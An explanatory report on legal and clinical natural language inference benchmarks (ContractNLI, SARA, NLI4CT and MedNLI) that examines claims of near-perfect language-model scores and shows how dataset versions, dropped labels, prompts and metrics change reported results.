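# Benchmark saturation in legal and clinical natural language inference

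## Natural language inference and the three test sets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a text (the premise) supports a statement (the hypothesis), rules it out or leaves it open. The labels for these three answers are entailment, contradiction and neutral. The task used to be called recognising textual entailment, and computer scientists have run contests in it since the mid-2000s to check whether a program has understood what it read.

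*Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) lists SNLI, a collection of 570,000 pairs, as the first large NLI dataset. In one everyday example from SNLI, the premise describes a soccer game with several males playing, the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport", and the label is entailment. With the same premise, "The pitch is empty" would be a contradiction, and "The home side is winning" would be neutral because the premise doesn't include the score. Even the entailment label doesn't follow from logic alone, since a reader has to know that soccer is a sport and assume that the males are men rather than boys. NLI labels record what a sensible reader would conclude, so people sometimes disagree about them.

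*Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018) describes how people wrote SNLI's hypotheses. Each writer saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one sentence that was clearly true of the photo, one that was clearly false and one that might be either. Specialist sets also use variants of this method, so many hypotheses come from someone who already had the label in mind.

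Three of those specialist sets apply the task to professional work: ContractNLI (contracts), SARA (tax statutes) and NLI4CT (clinical trial reports). Researchers report that recent language models score near the top on them without task-specific training. But the sets differ in what counts as a premise, the number of labels and the scoring method, and two have several versions. The table also includes MedNLI, an older clinical set, because its name is easy to confuse with one of the others.

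| Set | Year | Premise | Hypotheses | Labels | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | 2021 | A whole non-disclosure agreement (607 of them) | The same 17 for every contract | Three | Accuracy, F1 per label |
| SARA | 2020 | Tax-law sections and a short case | 276 entailment cases, plus 100 questions about tax owed | Two, or a dollar amount | Accuracy |
| NLI4CT | 2023 | One section of one or two trial reports | 2,400 statements | Two | F1 |
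| NLI4CT-P ("BioMedNLI") | 2024 | As in NLI4CT | Adds 6,942 altered statements | Two | F1, faithfulness, consistency |
| MedNLI | 2018 | A sentence from a patient's notes | 14,049, three per premise | Three | Accuracy |

Evaluators can test a language model on these items zero-shot or few-shot. A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the item itself, with no solved examples, and the evaluator has not trained the model on the task. In the soccer case, the model would get the caption, the hypothesis and a request to pick a label. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, tried both on SARA. Their zero-shot prompt gave a premise and a hypothesis and ended with the word "Answer". One of their few-shot prompts placed four similar solved cases before the item, two with each label. They also ran the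 zero-shot prompt with and without the text of the statute. Including the statute does not make a test few-shot, because the statute is part of the question. Even in a zero-shot test, the model's original training data may have included the statute or the test itself.

Accuracy is the share of items a system gets right. F1 combines precision and recall for one label at a time. For the "entailment" label, precision (P) is the share of the system's "entailment" answers that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of true entailments that it finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a system has to do well on both precision and recall to score well. Accuracy and F1 can differ considerably on the same set of answers.

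### ContractNLI

Companies pay professionals to read contracts, but small firms and individuals often sign without that help. Earlier datasets for automating this work tested whether a program could find the clause on a given topic. Koreeda and Manning (2021) designed *ContractNLI* to test whether a program could also work out what the clause provides. They treated the contract as a premise and wrote the kind of hypotheses a reviewing lawyer would want settled.

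Every contract in the set is a non-disclosure agreement, in which the recipient of confidential information promises to protect it. These agreements are fairly easy to collect, and using only one type of contract allowed more detailed questions. Koreeda and Manning found 375 of their 607 agreements as PDFs through search engines. The other 232 came from EDGAR, the public filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where they filtered almost 13 million filings down to 28,780 candidates and screened those by hand. They left out agreements between employers and employees, and confidentiality terms inside larger deals such as mergers, because these read quite differently.

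The 17 hypotheses came from comparing agreements, and paralegals reviewed them. They cover whether the recipient may copy the information, whether the recipient must return or destroy it when the agreement ends, whether some obligations continue afterwards, and similar questions. ContractNLI is unusual in pairing all 17 with every contract, including the test contracts, on the reasoning that a lawyer looks for the same things in every contract of a given type. A hypothesis can be true of one contract and false of another, so its wording alone does not determine the label, though a program can still learn the most common label for each hypothesis. Koreeda and Manning point out that one could build a separate text classifier for each of the 17.

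The labels are entailment, contradiction and "not mentioned", which is this set's name for neutral. For entailment or contradiction, the system must also pick out the evidence spans, which are the sentences or list items that justify the answer. The average training contract has about 78 spans to choose from and about 2,250 tokens (words and pieces of words), and the longest exceeds 11,500 tokens. In the development set, 28% of the entailment and contradiction pairs had evidence in separate parts of the contract, sometimes pages apart.

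One of Koreeda and Manning's examples shows how a label can depend on distant text. Suppose a contract lets the recipient give access to the confidential information "only to its Representatives". They treat this clause as enough to entail hypothesis 5, "Receiving Party may share some Confidential Information with some of Receiving Party's employees". The clause alone is not enough to entail hypothesis 6, which is about sharing with third parties such as consultants and professional advisors. If a definition elsewhere in the contract includes professional advisors among the "Representatives", hypothesis 6 is entailed too, and the evidence has to include both passages.

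Exceptions can also change the correct label. A clause may forbid disclosure to "any person or entity" and then add "except its employees or partners", and a reader who stops before the exception will give hypothesis 5 the opposite label. Among the same development pairs, 12% had such an exception in the same span as the rule and 7% had one in a different span.

A computational linguistics researcher did the main labelling, with help from two workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researcher reviewed most of the test contracts in full, but only the passages the workers had marked in the training contracts. No practising lawyer appears in the description of the labelling, so the answer key may be wrong when a model disagrees with it about a subtle clause.

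The contracts are split into 423 for training, 61 for development and 123 for testing. Each contract is paired with 17 hypotheses, so the test set has 2,091 pairs. Contradictions are much rarer than the other two labels, so a system could have high accuracy while handling them badly. Koreeda and Manning therefore report F1 for contradiction and for entailment as well as accuracy. For the evidence, they report mean average precision, which is higher when a system ranks the right passages above the wrong ones, and precision when the system is set to find 80% of the evidence. A later evaluation that reports only label accuracy does not measure how well a system finds evidence.

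*LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tests for language models, includes a widely used shorter version that republishes 14 of the original 17 hypotheses as separate tasks. Its inputs average between 60 and 84 words, so the model receives roughly a clause instead of a whole contract. This mostly removes the need to find the relevant passage, which is a large part of the work in the original. *LegalBench* also uses a different score, balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight however rare it is.

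### SARA

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, built SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment) to test whether a program can apply written rules to facts. Their interest in statutes was partly theoretical, since a legal rule holds because a legislature wrote it down and may be stated exactly once, whereas a program can learn most everyday knowledge from many texts that repeat it.

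SARA uses simplified versions of nine sections of the US Internal Revenue Code, covering income tax rates, marital status, dependents, deductions and exemptions, and the federal unemployment tax on employers. Highly specific provisions, such as those on the employment of sailors, were cut, and the remaining text refers only to the nine sections. It keeps the code's numbering and much of its awkwardness, including exceptions, cross-references and rules that depend on dates. Because the simplified text is not current law, the correct answer to a SARA case can differ from the correct answer under the real code, and a model that relies on memorized text from the real code may be wrong.

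For each subsection, the creators wrote two short cases, one where the subsection applies and one where it does not. A law professor checked the cases for coherence and plausibility. The resulting 276 entailment cases are split evenly between entailment and contradiction, with no neutral label. The creators put 176 cases in the training set and 100 in the test set, keeping each pair together so that no program could be trained on one case and tested on its partner. The cases average about 46 words. Blair-Stanek and colleagues count 193 that involve numbers and 83 that do not.

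One sample item tests section 7703(a)(2), under which a person legally separated from a spouse under a decree of divorce "shall not be considered as married". The premise is that Alice and Bob married on April 5th, 2012 and were legally separated under a decree of divorce on September 16th, 2017. The hypothesis is that section 7703(a)(2) applies to Alice for the year 2012. The label is contradiction, because Alice and Bob were not separated until 2017. If the hypothesis gave the year as 2018, the label would be entailment. A reader can label the item without legal training but must notice which date matters.

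The other 100 cases ask how much tax someone owes. Holzenberger and colleagues made them by combining pairs of the entailment cases and removing any inconsistencies by hand, and they split them into 80 for training and 20 for testing. Answering one can involve all nine sections and several steps of arithmetic. The test for a correct amount is fairly generous. If y is the true tax and ŷ the answer, the answer counts when

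|y − ŷ| / max(0.1y, 5000) < 1,

that is, when it is off by less than 10% or less than $5,000, whichever is larger. The rule follows the tax code's own idea of a "substantial understatement". Since 10% exceeds $5,000 only for bills above $50,000, and the median answer in the set is about $17,400, the flat $5,000 decides most of the cases. For someone who owes $4,000, an answer of zero passes.

*LegalBench* uses the same 100 cases but applies a stricter rule, accepting only answers within 10% of the true amount. If the true bill is $20,000, an answer of $24,000 is correct under the original rule but not under the *LegalBench* rule. Two papers can therefore report different accuracies for identical answers. "SARA accuracy" is hard to interpret unless a paper states whether it covers the entailment cases or the amounts and, for the amounts, which tolerance it used.

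Unlike the other sets, SARA includes a hand translation of all its statutes and cases into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Each subsection is written as a rule, and each case as a list of facts built from 61 basic relations, such as a marriage, its parties and its start date. The question is written as a query. For example, `s7703_b_3(alice,home,2018)` asks whether section 7703(b)(3) applies to Alice maintaining her home in 2018. The program answers every case correctly.

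That perfect score shows that the answers follow from the rules once someone has expressed everything correctly, so it is hard to blame a model's wrong answer on vagueness in the law. People still had to add some everyday knowledge by hand, such as how family relationships work and that a marriage ends when a spouse dies. The Prolog version does not show that a computer can read statutes, because people read them first. Experts have to write the code, and Holzenberger and colleagues warn that small mistakes in it can lead to "catastrophic failure".

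The translation has nonetheless made possible a second way of using SARA. In direct answering, the model reads the case and the rules and gives the answer itself. In translation to Prolog, the model turns the case into logical facts, and a logic program computes the answer. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) uses the hand-made translations that come with the 376 cases. The two methods test different skills, so a result from one should not be treated as a result from the other.

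*Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2021) introduced SARA v2 a year after the original, adding annotations that break the problem into four steps. A system first finds the placeholders in a rule, such as "a taxpayer", and then works out which of them refer to the same thing. Next it maps the logical links between subsections. Finally it fills in the placeholders from the facts of the case, which includes deciding whether the subsection applies. The annotations were meant to help researchers find the step where a system fails, which they cannot tell from a single yes-or-no answer.

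### NLI4CT and the 2024 edition

ClinicalTrials.gov, a register run by the US National Library of Medicine, holds more than 400,000 trial reports, too many for any clinician to read. Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2023) built the *NLI4CT* dataset to encourage programs that can check a claim against such reports and find the relevant passages. They downloaded 1,000 reports of breast cancer trials in December 2021 and divided each into four sections: eligibility criteria, intervention (the treatment and its schedule), results and adverse events. Each premise is one section of one report or, for the 40% of items whose hypothesis compares two trials, the matching sections of both reports.

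Four domain experts wrote the hypotheses, which this dataset calls statements, and one of them did most of the work. An expert wrote a true statement about a section, preferably one that required reading several lines, then rewrote it as a false one of similar style and length so that style would not reveal the label. The work took about 260 hours and produced 2,400 statements: 1,700 for training, 200 for development and 500 for testing, with the two labels equally common. The experts also marked the evidence for each statement, on average about 8 of the 22 facts in a premise, and in a second task, systems have to find this evidence.

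With only two labels, a statement that the trial report does not address must still be given one of them. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The premise is an intervention section that lists a once-daily oral dose of 10 mg of empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, and the statement is "The primary trial has 2 separate cohorts". The section doesn't mention cohorts or separate treatment groups, and the statement is labelled a contradiction because a report of a trial with two cohorts would have described them. This is called a closed-world assumption. In ContractNLI, a statement that the contract does not address is labelled "not mentioned", so a model that applies this convention to clinical trials will be marked wrong even if it has read the report correctly.

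Some labels also rest on assumptions about the world. In another example from the same paper, one cohort receives 0.04 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight and a second receives 0.01 mg per kilogram. The statement is that everyone in the first cohort gets a higher dose than anyone in the second. The worked reasoning assumes that the lightest patient in the first cohort weighs 40 kg and the heaviest in the second weighs 150 kg. Their doses would be 1.6 mg and 1.5 mg, so the label is entailment. If a patient in the first cohort weighed 35 kg, the dose would be 1.4 mg and the label would flip.

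To check the labels, Jullien and colleagues had three volunteers reclassify 100 random test items. The volunteers matched the official labels 85% of the time on average and agreed closely with one another (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some of the 15% of answers that differed will be volunteers' mistakes, and some may be due to mistakes in the labels. The paper does not separate the two, so it is unclear how high a perfect reader could score.

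*SemEval-2023 Task 7* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest based on the dataset at SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions. The stated metric is macro F1, normally the average of the F1 scores for each label, but the published scores appear to be F1 for entailment alone. The organisers give 0.667 as the score of a system that always answers with a single label. That is the F1 for entailment with precision of 0.5 and recall of 1, whereas the average over both labels would be 0.333. An F1 of 0.65 on the 2023 leaderboard is therefore no better than answering "entailment" every time, though it would look respectable to a reader who took it for a macro average.

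For 2024 the organisers made the test harder to pass by superficial means. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, kept the trial reports and original statements and added altered copies of the development and test statements. They named the result NLI4CT-P, with P for "perturbed". One original statement is that the primary trial's intervention protocol "lasts a total of 14 days", which the premise entails. Its altered versions look like this:

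| Alteration | What becomes of the statement | Meaning | Number in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The treatment plan "has a duration of 14 days" | Kept | 1,500 |
| Contradictory rewording | The protocol "spans an entire year" | Changed | 1,500 |
| Added definition | An unrelated medical definition stands next to the original sentence | Kept | 1,500 |
| Numerical paraphrase | The protocol "lasts 2 weeks" | Kept | 224 |
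| Numerical contradiction | The protocol "lasts a total of 3 hours" | Changed | 276 |

The definitions came from a medical thesaurus. For the other alterations, the organisers used OpenAI's models, mainly ChatGPT, and corrected the output by hand. Where they could, they altered each statement three times in each way, so three of the counts are exactly three times 500. The numerical alterations are fewer because many statements contain no numbers. The organisers left the training set unchanged and kept the types of alteration secret until the contest closed, so that nobody could train for them. The rule that contradictory rewordings always carry the label contradiction looks risky. It is safe when the original statement is true, but a statement that denies a false original may well be true, and the label's accuracy then depends on the manual check.

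The altered statements have two new scores, faithfulness and consistency. Faithfulness is calculated on altered statements whose correct label has changed and whose originals the system got right. It is the share of these on which the system changes its answer, as it should. Consistency is the share of altered statements with an unchanged label on which the system gives the same answer as it gave to the original, whether or not that answer was correct. For example, if a system accepts "14 days", also accepting "2 weeks" helps its consistency, and rejecting "3 hours" helps its faithfulness.

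Neither score means much alone. A system that always answers "entailment" has perfect consistency and zero faithfulness. High faithfulness can also mislead. When a label changes, it usually changes from entailment to contradiction, so a system that tends to answer "contradiction" whenever the wording changes will score well. Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024) noticed this problem with their own contest entry in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*. Their model did well on contradictions and much worse on harmless paraphrases, and they concluded that it was oversensitive to wording.

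The 2024 contest still reports F1, but only on the 500 original test statements. The 5,000 altered statements count only towards faithfulness and consistency. A high F1 on "the 2024 edition" is therefore a score on the 2023 statements and does not measure how well the system handles the alterations.

*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models on all three specialist sets, uses the name "BioMedNLI" for the 2024 dataset of Jullien, Valentino and Freitas. The name is shortened from the contest's title, "Safe Biomedical Natural Language Inference for Clinical Trials", and does not refer to a separate collection.

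### MedNLI

MedNLI is a separate dataset from NLI4CT, five years older and with a different kind of premise. Romanov and Shivade released it in 2018 because clinical language processing had few large labelled datasets, largely for reasons of patient privacy. They took 4,683 sentences from the "Past Medical History" sections of anonymised hospital notes in a database called MIMIC-III. Four clinicians followed the SNLI procedure and wrote three hypotheses for each sentence, producing 14,049 pairs, with 11,232 for training, 1,395 for development and 1,422 for testing. In the example from their instructions, the premise is "Patient has type II diabetes". "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" is an entailment, "Patient has hypertension" is neutral, and a statement that the patient's insulin levels are normal without medication is a contradiction. Models are usually scored by accuracy. Each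 premise is a single sentence of about 20 words, so models have little text to search, and much of the difficulty is in knowing what the medical terms imply. Access to MedNLI requires certification for MIMIC-III, whereas anyone can download the trial reports used in NLI4CT.

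## How high the scores are, and on which version of each task

### The source of the near-perfect claim

The claim of near-perfect scores on these sets comes from a footnote in an October 2025 paper by Nananukul and colleagues. They wrote that newer language models score between 0.90 and 0.95 on "existing NLI benchmarks" with only basic prompting, which they called "near-perfect" accuracy. They gave this as their reason for rewriting the hypotheses of ContractNLI, SARA and BioMedNLI (their name for the 2024 edition of NLI4CT) to make them harder, and referred readers to a pilot study in an appendix.

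Most of the pilot scores are lower than that. The pilot tested three models on the original hypotheses from two of the sets. On ContractNLI, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 90.2%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 86.1% and the smaller GPT-4o mini 81.1%. On BioMedNLI, GPT-4o scored 90.1%, GPT-4o mini 85.6% and Llama 81.2%. No model reached 90% on both sets, and the six scores average about 86%.

No score in the pilot reaches the upper end of the footnote's range. The only higher figure in the appendix is a quoted 82% to 96% for GPT-4 on ContractNLI, said to vary by contract type. That is puzzling, since every contract in the set is a non-disclosure agreement. Nananukul and colleagues credit the quoted figure to two papers from 2024. One, by Narendra, Shetty and Ratnaparkhi, leaves out every pair labelled "not mentioned", as Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) point out in *Breaking Bureaucracy*. The other,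 by Yao and colleagues, is about few-shot prompting. The 96% is therefore poor evidence for what basic prompting achieves on the full task.

The pilot did not include SARA. The appendix quotes a score of 86.8% for GPT-4 on SARA, citing two papers from 2023, one of which is the Blair-Stanek study of the older GPT-3. It also quotes 79.3% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BioMedNLI.

In the same appendix, Nananukul and colleagues report results for two older classifiers, versions of BERT and RoBERTa that other developers had trained on general NLI data. These scored between 63% and 70% on the original hypotheses of all three sets. The chat models of 2024 did much better, but "near-perfect" overstates what the pilot found.

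### Which clinical items the pilot used

It is also unclear which BioMedNLI items these scores are based on. Nananukul and colleagues say their BioMedNLI test set is the same size as the original test set, which they give as 200 items. But the published test set has 500 original statements, plus 5,000 altered ones in the 2024 edition, while the development set has 200. They most likely used the development set and called it the test set, at least for their main experiments with rewritten hypotheses. Contest organisers release development items with their answers so that teams can tune their systems, and a score on them is normally preliminary.

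The pilot's three BioMedNLI scores (81.2%, 85.6% and 90.1%) could not all have come from single runs on either the 200-item or the 500-item split. Accuracy on 200 items is always a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, and none of the three scores is. Accuracy on 500 items is always a multiple of 0.2 points, which rules out the 90.1%. The pilot may have used a larger pool that included altered statements, or averaged several runs, but the appendix gives no item counts that would settle it.

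The SARA count also doesn't match the published data. Nananukul and colleagues give the size of the original test set as 261, but the published entailment data has 276 cases, of which only 100 are for testing. The scores may still be correct, but readers can't compare them item for item with other published results, and they are weak support for a general statement about "existing NLI benchmarks".

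### SARA: above 90% for many reasoning models

The footnote's range best fits SARA, the one set the pilot left out. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, May 2026) gave twelve models the full text of SARA's statutes and had them answer the entailment cases directly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 94.85%. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.1 both scored 93.75%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.01%, and seven of the twelve models were above 90%. The lowest scores were 83.7% for Llama 3.1 405B and 83.46% for GPT-4o.

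These percentages fit 272 cases, which is the whole entailment set minus four cases that the team kept as prompt examples. The scores therefore cover both SARA's training and test cases. Using both is reasonable for a model not fine-tuned on SARA, but it makes the scores hard to compare with older results on the 100 test cases. The two leaders are only three cases apart, with Gemini 3 Pro getting 258 right and GPT-5.1 getting 255.

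Newer models did not always score higher, as GPT-5.2 scored 89.71%, below both GPT-5 (92.65%) and GPT-5.1. Scores differed more clearly between reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and ordinary chat models. The chat models GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 all scored below 86%.

Hu, Yu and colleagues had found much the same a year earlier. Kordjamshidi and colleagues reprint a selection of those 2025 scores, in which the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview lead with 91.79% and 91.18%. An early preview of QwQ-32B, also a reasoning model, has the lowest score, 71.32%. Two of the listed models have noticeably different scores in the 2026 results. GPT-4o went from 87.87% to 83.46%, and Llama 3.1 405B went from 80.88% to 83.7%. The cases were the same or nearly the same, so the differences presumably come from the prompts and settings.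 Prompts and settings could also explain a gap of three or four points between two models in separate papers.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also divide the cases into 100 that need numerical reasoning and 172 that need only the legal concepts, such as whether someone counts as a dependent. GPT-4o scored lower on the numerical cases (80%) than on the conceptual ones (85%). The strongest models did better on the numerical cases. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99% on those and 92% on the conceptual ones, and GPT-5 scored 98% and 90%. Nearly all of Gemini's 14 mistakes were on conceptual cases. The cases are yes-or-no questions that often propose an amount for the model to check. Scores are much lower when the model has to work out the tax itself (10% for GPT-4o).

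Scores also depend on how the models answer. In a second experiment, the same models answered by translating to Prolog instead of answering directly. Gemini 3 Pro's entailment score fell from 94.85% to 86.80%, and no model scored above 87%. Gemini fell from 92% to 80% on the conceptual cases but stayed at 98% on the numerical ones. GPT-4o rose from 80% to 92% on the numerical cases and fell from 85% to 76% on the conceptual ones. A SARA entailment score in the mid-80s can therefore come from a weak model answering directly or a strong one using Prolog.

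### ContractNLI: lower scores on the whole contract

On ContractNLI in its original form, the 2026 results are well below 90%. Baratov and colleagues tested ten open models zero-shot on all 2,091 test pairs, with the whole contract in the prompt and all three labels available. They wanted models that government inspectors could run on their own computers, since inspectors handle confidential documents. Google's Gemma-4 26B scored highest at 81.2%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 27B at 79.3%. The lowest score was 57.5%, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3, compared with 46.3% for always answering "entailment".

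All ten models scored below a much older system. When Koreeda and Manning published ContractNLI, they fine-tuned a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the dataset's training contracts and reported 87.5% accuracy. Baratov and colleagues retrained it from the published code and got 86.9%. The BERT system had an advantage because it learned from 423 labelled contracts how the annotators apply the 17 hypotheses, while the newer models had only a short instruction. Still, models from 2026 should not trail it by almost six points if basic prompting now gives near-perfect accuracy on this task.

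*HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores again. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 ContractNLI pairs and asked each question ten times, with the models' reasoning mode switched off. Qwen3.5 scored 70.5% with 35 billion parameters, 72.9% with 122 billion and 71.4% with 397 billion. All three models got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, which does not support the paper's description of ContractNLI as one of three "near-saturation tasks" for models of this size. The researchers had picked it because their method for making test items harder needed a test that models already do well on.

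Both studies used open models, so they don't show how the strongest proprietary models would do on the full task. The pilot's 90.2% for Llama 3.3 70B looks odd beside their results. That model dates from December 2024, yet it scored nine points above the best zero-shot model in the 2026 evaluation and three points above the fine-tuned BERT. An easier selection of pairs could explain the difference, as could the use of shorter passages instead of whole contracts. Until someone repeats the run and publishes the item list, the results on all 2,091 pairs are the better guide to the original task.

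### Dropping the "not mentioned" label

How an evaluator treats the "not mentioned" label has one of the largest effects on ContractNLI scores. The label means that the contract is silent on the hypothesis. It applies to 903 of the 2,091 test pairs, and models often get it wrong. Gemma-4 26B recognised 92% of the true entailments but only 72% of the "not mentioned" pairs, and it labelled most of the others as entailments. The "not mentioned" pairs accounted for about 250 of its roughly 390 mistakes.

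One of the contracts that Kumaran and colleagues reprint shows why silence is hard to recognise. It is a 1999 agreement between two drug companies, CombiChem and DuPont Pharmaceuticals, and the hypothesis is that the recipient must destroy or return some confidential information when the agreement ends. Many non-disclosure agreements have such a clause. This one does not, so the label is "not mentioned". A reader who knows what these contracts usually contain may fill in the missing term from habit. (The largest Qwen3.5 model got this one right in all ten attempts.)

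Baratov and colleagues publish the counts of right and wrong answers for each label, so it is possible to work out what each model would have scored without the "not mentioned" pairs:

| Model | All 2,091 pairs | Without "not mentioned" (1,188 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 81.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 79.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 76.0% | 89.9% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 74.6% | 88.1% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 72.0% | 89.0% |

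The same answers score 7 to 17 points higher when contracts that don't address the hypothesis are removed, and the spread across the five models shrinks from nine points to four. The ranking also changes. Ministral-3 14B is last on the full set but moves ahead of Gemma-4 26B on the reduced one, because it tends to find support or conflict everywhere and the reduced set doesn't penalize that.

Even the right-hand column is a cautious estimate, because the models could still answer "not mentioned" and sometimes did so wrongly. If the evaluator also removed that option from the prompt, Gemma would have to choose between entailment and contradiction on the 51 pairs where it had wrongly answered "not mentioned". If it guessed all of them correctly, its score would rise to 92%. A model that scores 81% on the published task could therefore reach the footnote's 90–95% range without reading contracts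 any better. Narendra and colleagues made this kind of change because they were studying how well models find evidence, and a pair labelled "not mentioned" has no evidence to find.

### Two labels and a single clause

Kumaran and colleagues note that *LegalBench* also changes ContractNLI's task, reducing the possible answers from three to two. They used the three-way original for their own test. On balanced data, guessing is right half the time with two possible answers, instead of a third.

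If the task were only to decide whether the contract supports the hypothesis, with contradiction and silence both counting as "no", Gemma-4 26B's accuracy would be 86.6% instead of 81.2%. The model would no longer lose points for the 95 silent contracts it labelled as contradictions or the 16 contradictions it labelled as silent.

That calculation is still based on a model reading whole contracts, whereas *LegalBench* supplies only a clause or so. The shorter input should raise scores further, but we can't know by how much without running the same model on both lengths. A high score on the *LegalBench* contract tasks is evidence that a model understands a clause once someone has found it, but it is not a substitute for a ContractNLI score.

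### Prompt, output format, reasoning mode and compression

Baratov and colleagues used a plain prompt to ask whether the document "entails, contradicts, or is unrelated to the hypothesis" and then listed the three labels. "Unrelated" does not quite match the meaning of "not mentioned" in this dataset. A contract may discuss the return of documents at length without settling the point in the hypothesis, and a model that follows the instruction literally might not label such a contract unrelated. This wording may explain some of the errors on contracts that do not settle the hypothesis.

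Kumaran and colleagues used a more careful prompt, in which they defined "not mentioned" as neither supporting nor conflicting and told the model to be conservative and not to infer unstated legal terms. Yet their scores were lower; Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters got 71.4% on the 200 sampled pairs, while Baratov and colleagues measured 74.1% on the full test set for a 4-billion-parameter model of the same family, both without reasoning mode. A model about a hundred times larger should score higher. With only 200 pairs, chance could move the score by about six points either way, which could account for the whole gap. The instruction to be conservative may also have led the models to reject entailments that depend on a modest inference, though this is only a guess without a breakdown by label.

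Output format can greatly affect a score. An evaluation script has to find a label in each answer, and Baratov and colleagues counted answers without a readable label as wrong. When they let Qwen-3.5 27B use its reasoning mode without a fixed answer format, 68.6% of its answers had no readable label and its accuracy was 26.0%. About 83% of the readable answers in that run were correct, so the low score mostly reflects missing labels rather than a poor understanding of contracts. With a fixed format and no reasoning mode, the same model scored 79.6%.

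Reasoning mode had a small and mixed effect on ContractNLI. Gemma-4 26B did slightly better without it, scoring 82.7% with a fixed answer format, against 81.2% in the main results. Qwen-3.6 35B did best with reasoning and no fixed format (79.1%), a little worse with the format alone (77.4%) and worst with both (76.0%), the setting used in the main results. On SARA, by contrast, the reasoning models were well ahead. The SARA result compares different models rather than modes of one model, so the two findings are not directly comparable, but the difference fits the tasks. A tax case often requires several steps from rule to answer, whereas many ContractNLI pairs depend on finding a clause and deciding whether it settles the point. The fixed format also asked for a short explanation before the label, so the models could do some reasoning even with the mode off.

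All ten models in that evaluation were compressed to store each internal number in 4 bits of memory, where 16 is common. Compression lets a large model run on an ordinary graphics card but makes its numbers less precise. Baratov and colleagues did not test uncompressed versions, but they cite work by Liu and colleagues in which compression lowered scores on a different contract dataset. Gemma-4 26B may therefore score slightly higher than 81.2% without compression. Every model's accuracy changed by a point or less between settings of 0.1 and 0.5 for sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

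The ranking doesn't carry over to other legal texts either. On a small three-way set of statements from wills in Idaho, Gemma-4 26B scored 76.6%, while Qwen-3.6 35B, which was five points behind it on contracts, scored 90.3%.

### Accuracy and F1 for contradictions

Only 220 of the 2,091 ContractNLI test pairs are contradictions. A system that labelled every other pair correctly but never answered "contradiction" would have an accuracy of 89.5%, higher than any full-set result from 2026. It would not help a lawyer find the clauses that conflict with company policy.

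This weakness shows in F1 for the contradiction label, where some newer systems overtake the older one. The fine-tuned BERT, which has the highest accuracy, has an F1 of 0.357 for contradictions. Gemma-4 26B has 0.443, and several other zero-shot models match or beat BERT. BERT still leads on entailments, with 0.834 against 0.808. Whether fine-tuning or prompting works better on ContractNLI therefore depends on which mistakes matter more.

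These low F1 scores also need care, because they depend on how they are averaged. Across all its answers, Gemma made 280 contradiction calls, of which 152 were right, and there were 220 contradictions to find. Pooling the answers gives an F1 of 2 × 152 / (280 + 220), or about 0.61. The published 0.443 is lower because Baratov and colleagues follow Koreeda and Manning in computing scores for separate groups, apparently the 17 hypotheses, and then averaging them. Some hypotheses are rarely contradicted, so a few errors on those can pull the average down sharply. A paper that reported the pooled figure for the same answers would seem to have a much better model.

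### Clinical scores in 2026

A recent result for proprietary models on clinical text comes from BioNLI, a dataset separate from NLI4CT and MedNLI. Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian released it in 2022 and generated many of its examples to be adversarial, or deliberately difficult for a program. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample of BioNLI in a medical test that covers nine languages. In zero-shot tests in English, Gemini-3-Flash scored 79.33%, Claude Opus 4.8 78.00%, o4-mini 74.00%, GPT-5.4 73.33% and Claude Sonnet 5 72.67%.

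The percentages are consistent with a sample of 150 items, in which case the best and worst models differ by ten answers. The test also limited output to 32 tokens, enough for a label but not for a written argument, and longer answers might have raised the scores. Even so, five well-known models each got at least a fifth of the items wrong on a task that looks much like the clinical sets where others report scores of 90%.

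These scores also depend on the language of the test and the quality of the translation. Gemini-3-Flash fell from 79.33% in English to 71.33% in German, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 78.00% to 70.67%, although medical experts had checked and corrected the translations. On MedNLI, which is also part of *HealMed*, average accuracy was 3.4 points higher on the corrected Chinese text than on the raw machine translation, after an adjustment for the small change Chen and colleagues saw between two runs on the same English text.

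### The scores side by side

All scores in the table are accuracies on the original items. Each date is that of the publication reporting the score, and the model is often older.

| Dataset | Version | Model | Date | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | Original hypotheses, number of pairs not stated | Llama 3.3 70B | Oct 2025 | 90.2% | Nananukul and colleagues |
| ContractNLI | As above | GPT-4o | Oct 2025 | 86.1% | Nananukul and colleagues |
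| ContractNLI | Whole contract, three labels, 2,091 pairs | BERT, fine-tuned | 2026 | 86.9% | Baratov and colleagues |
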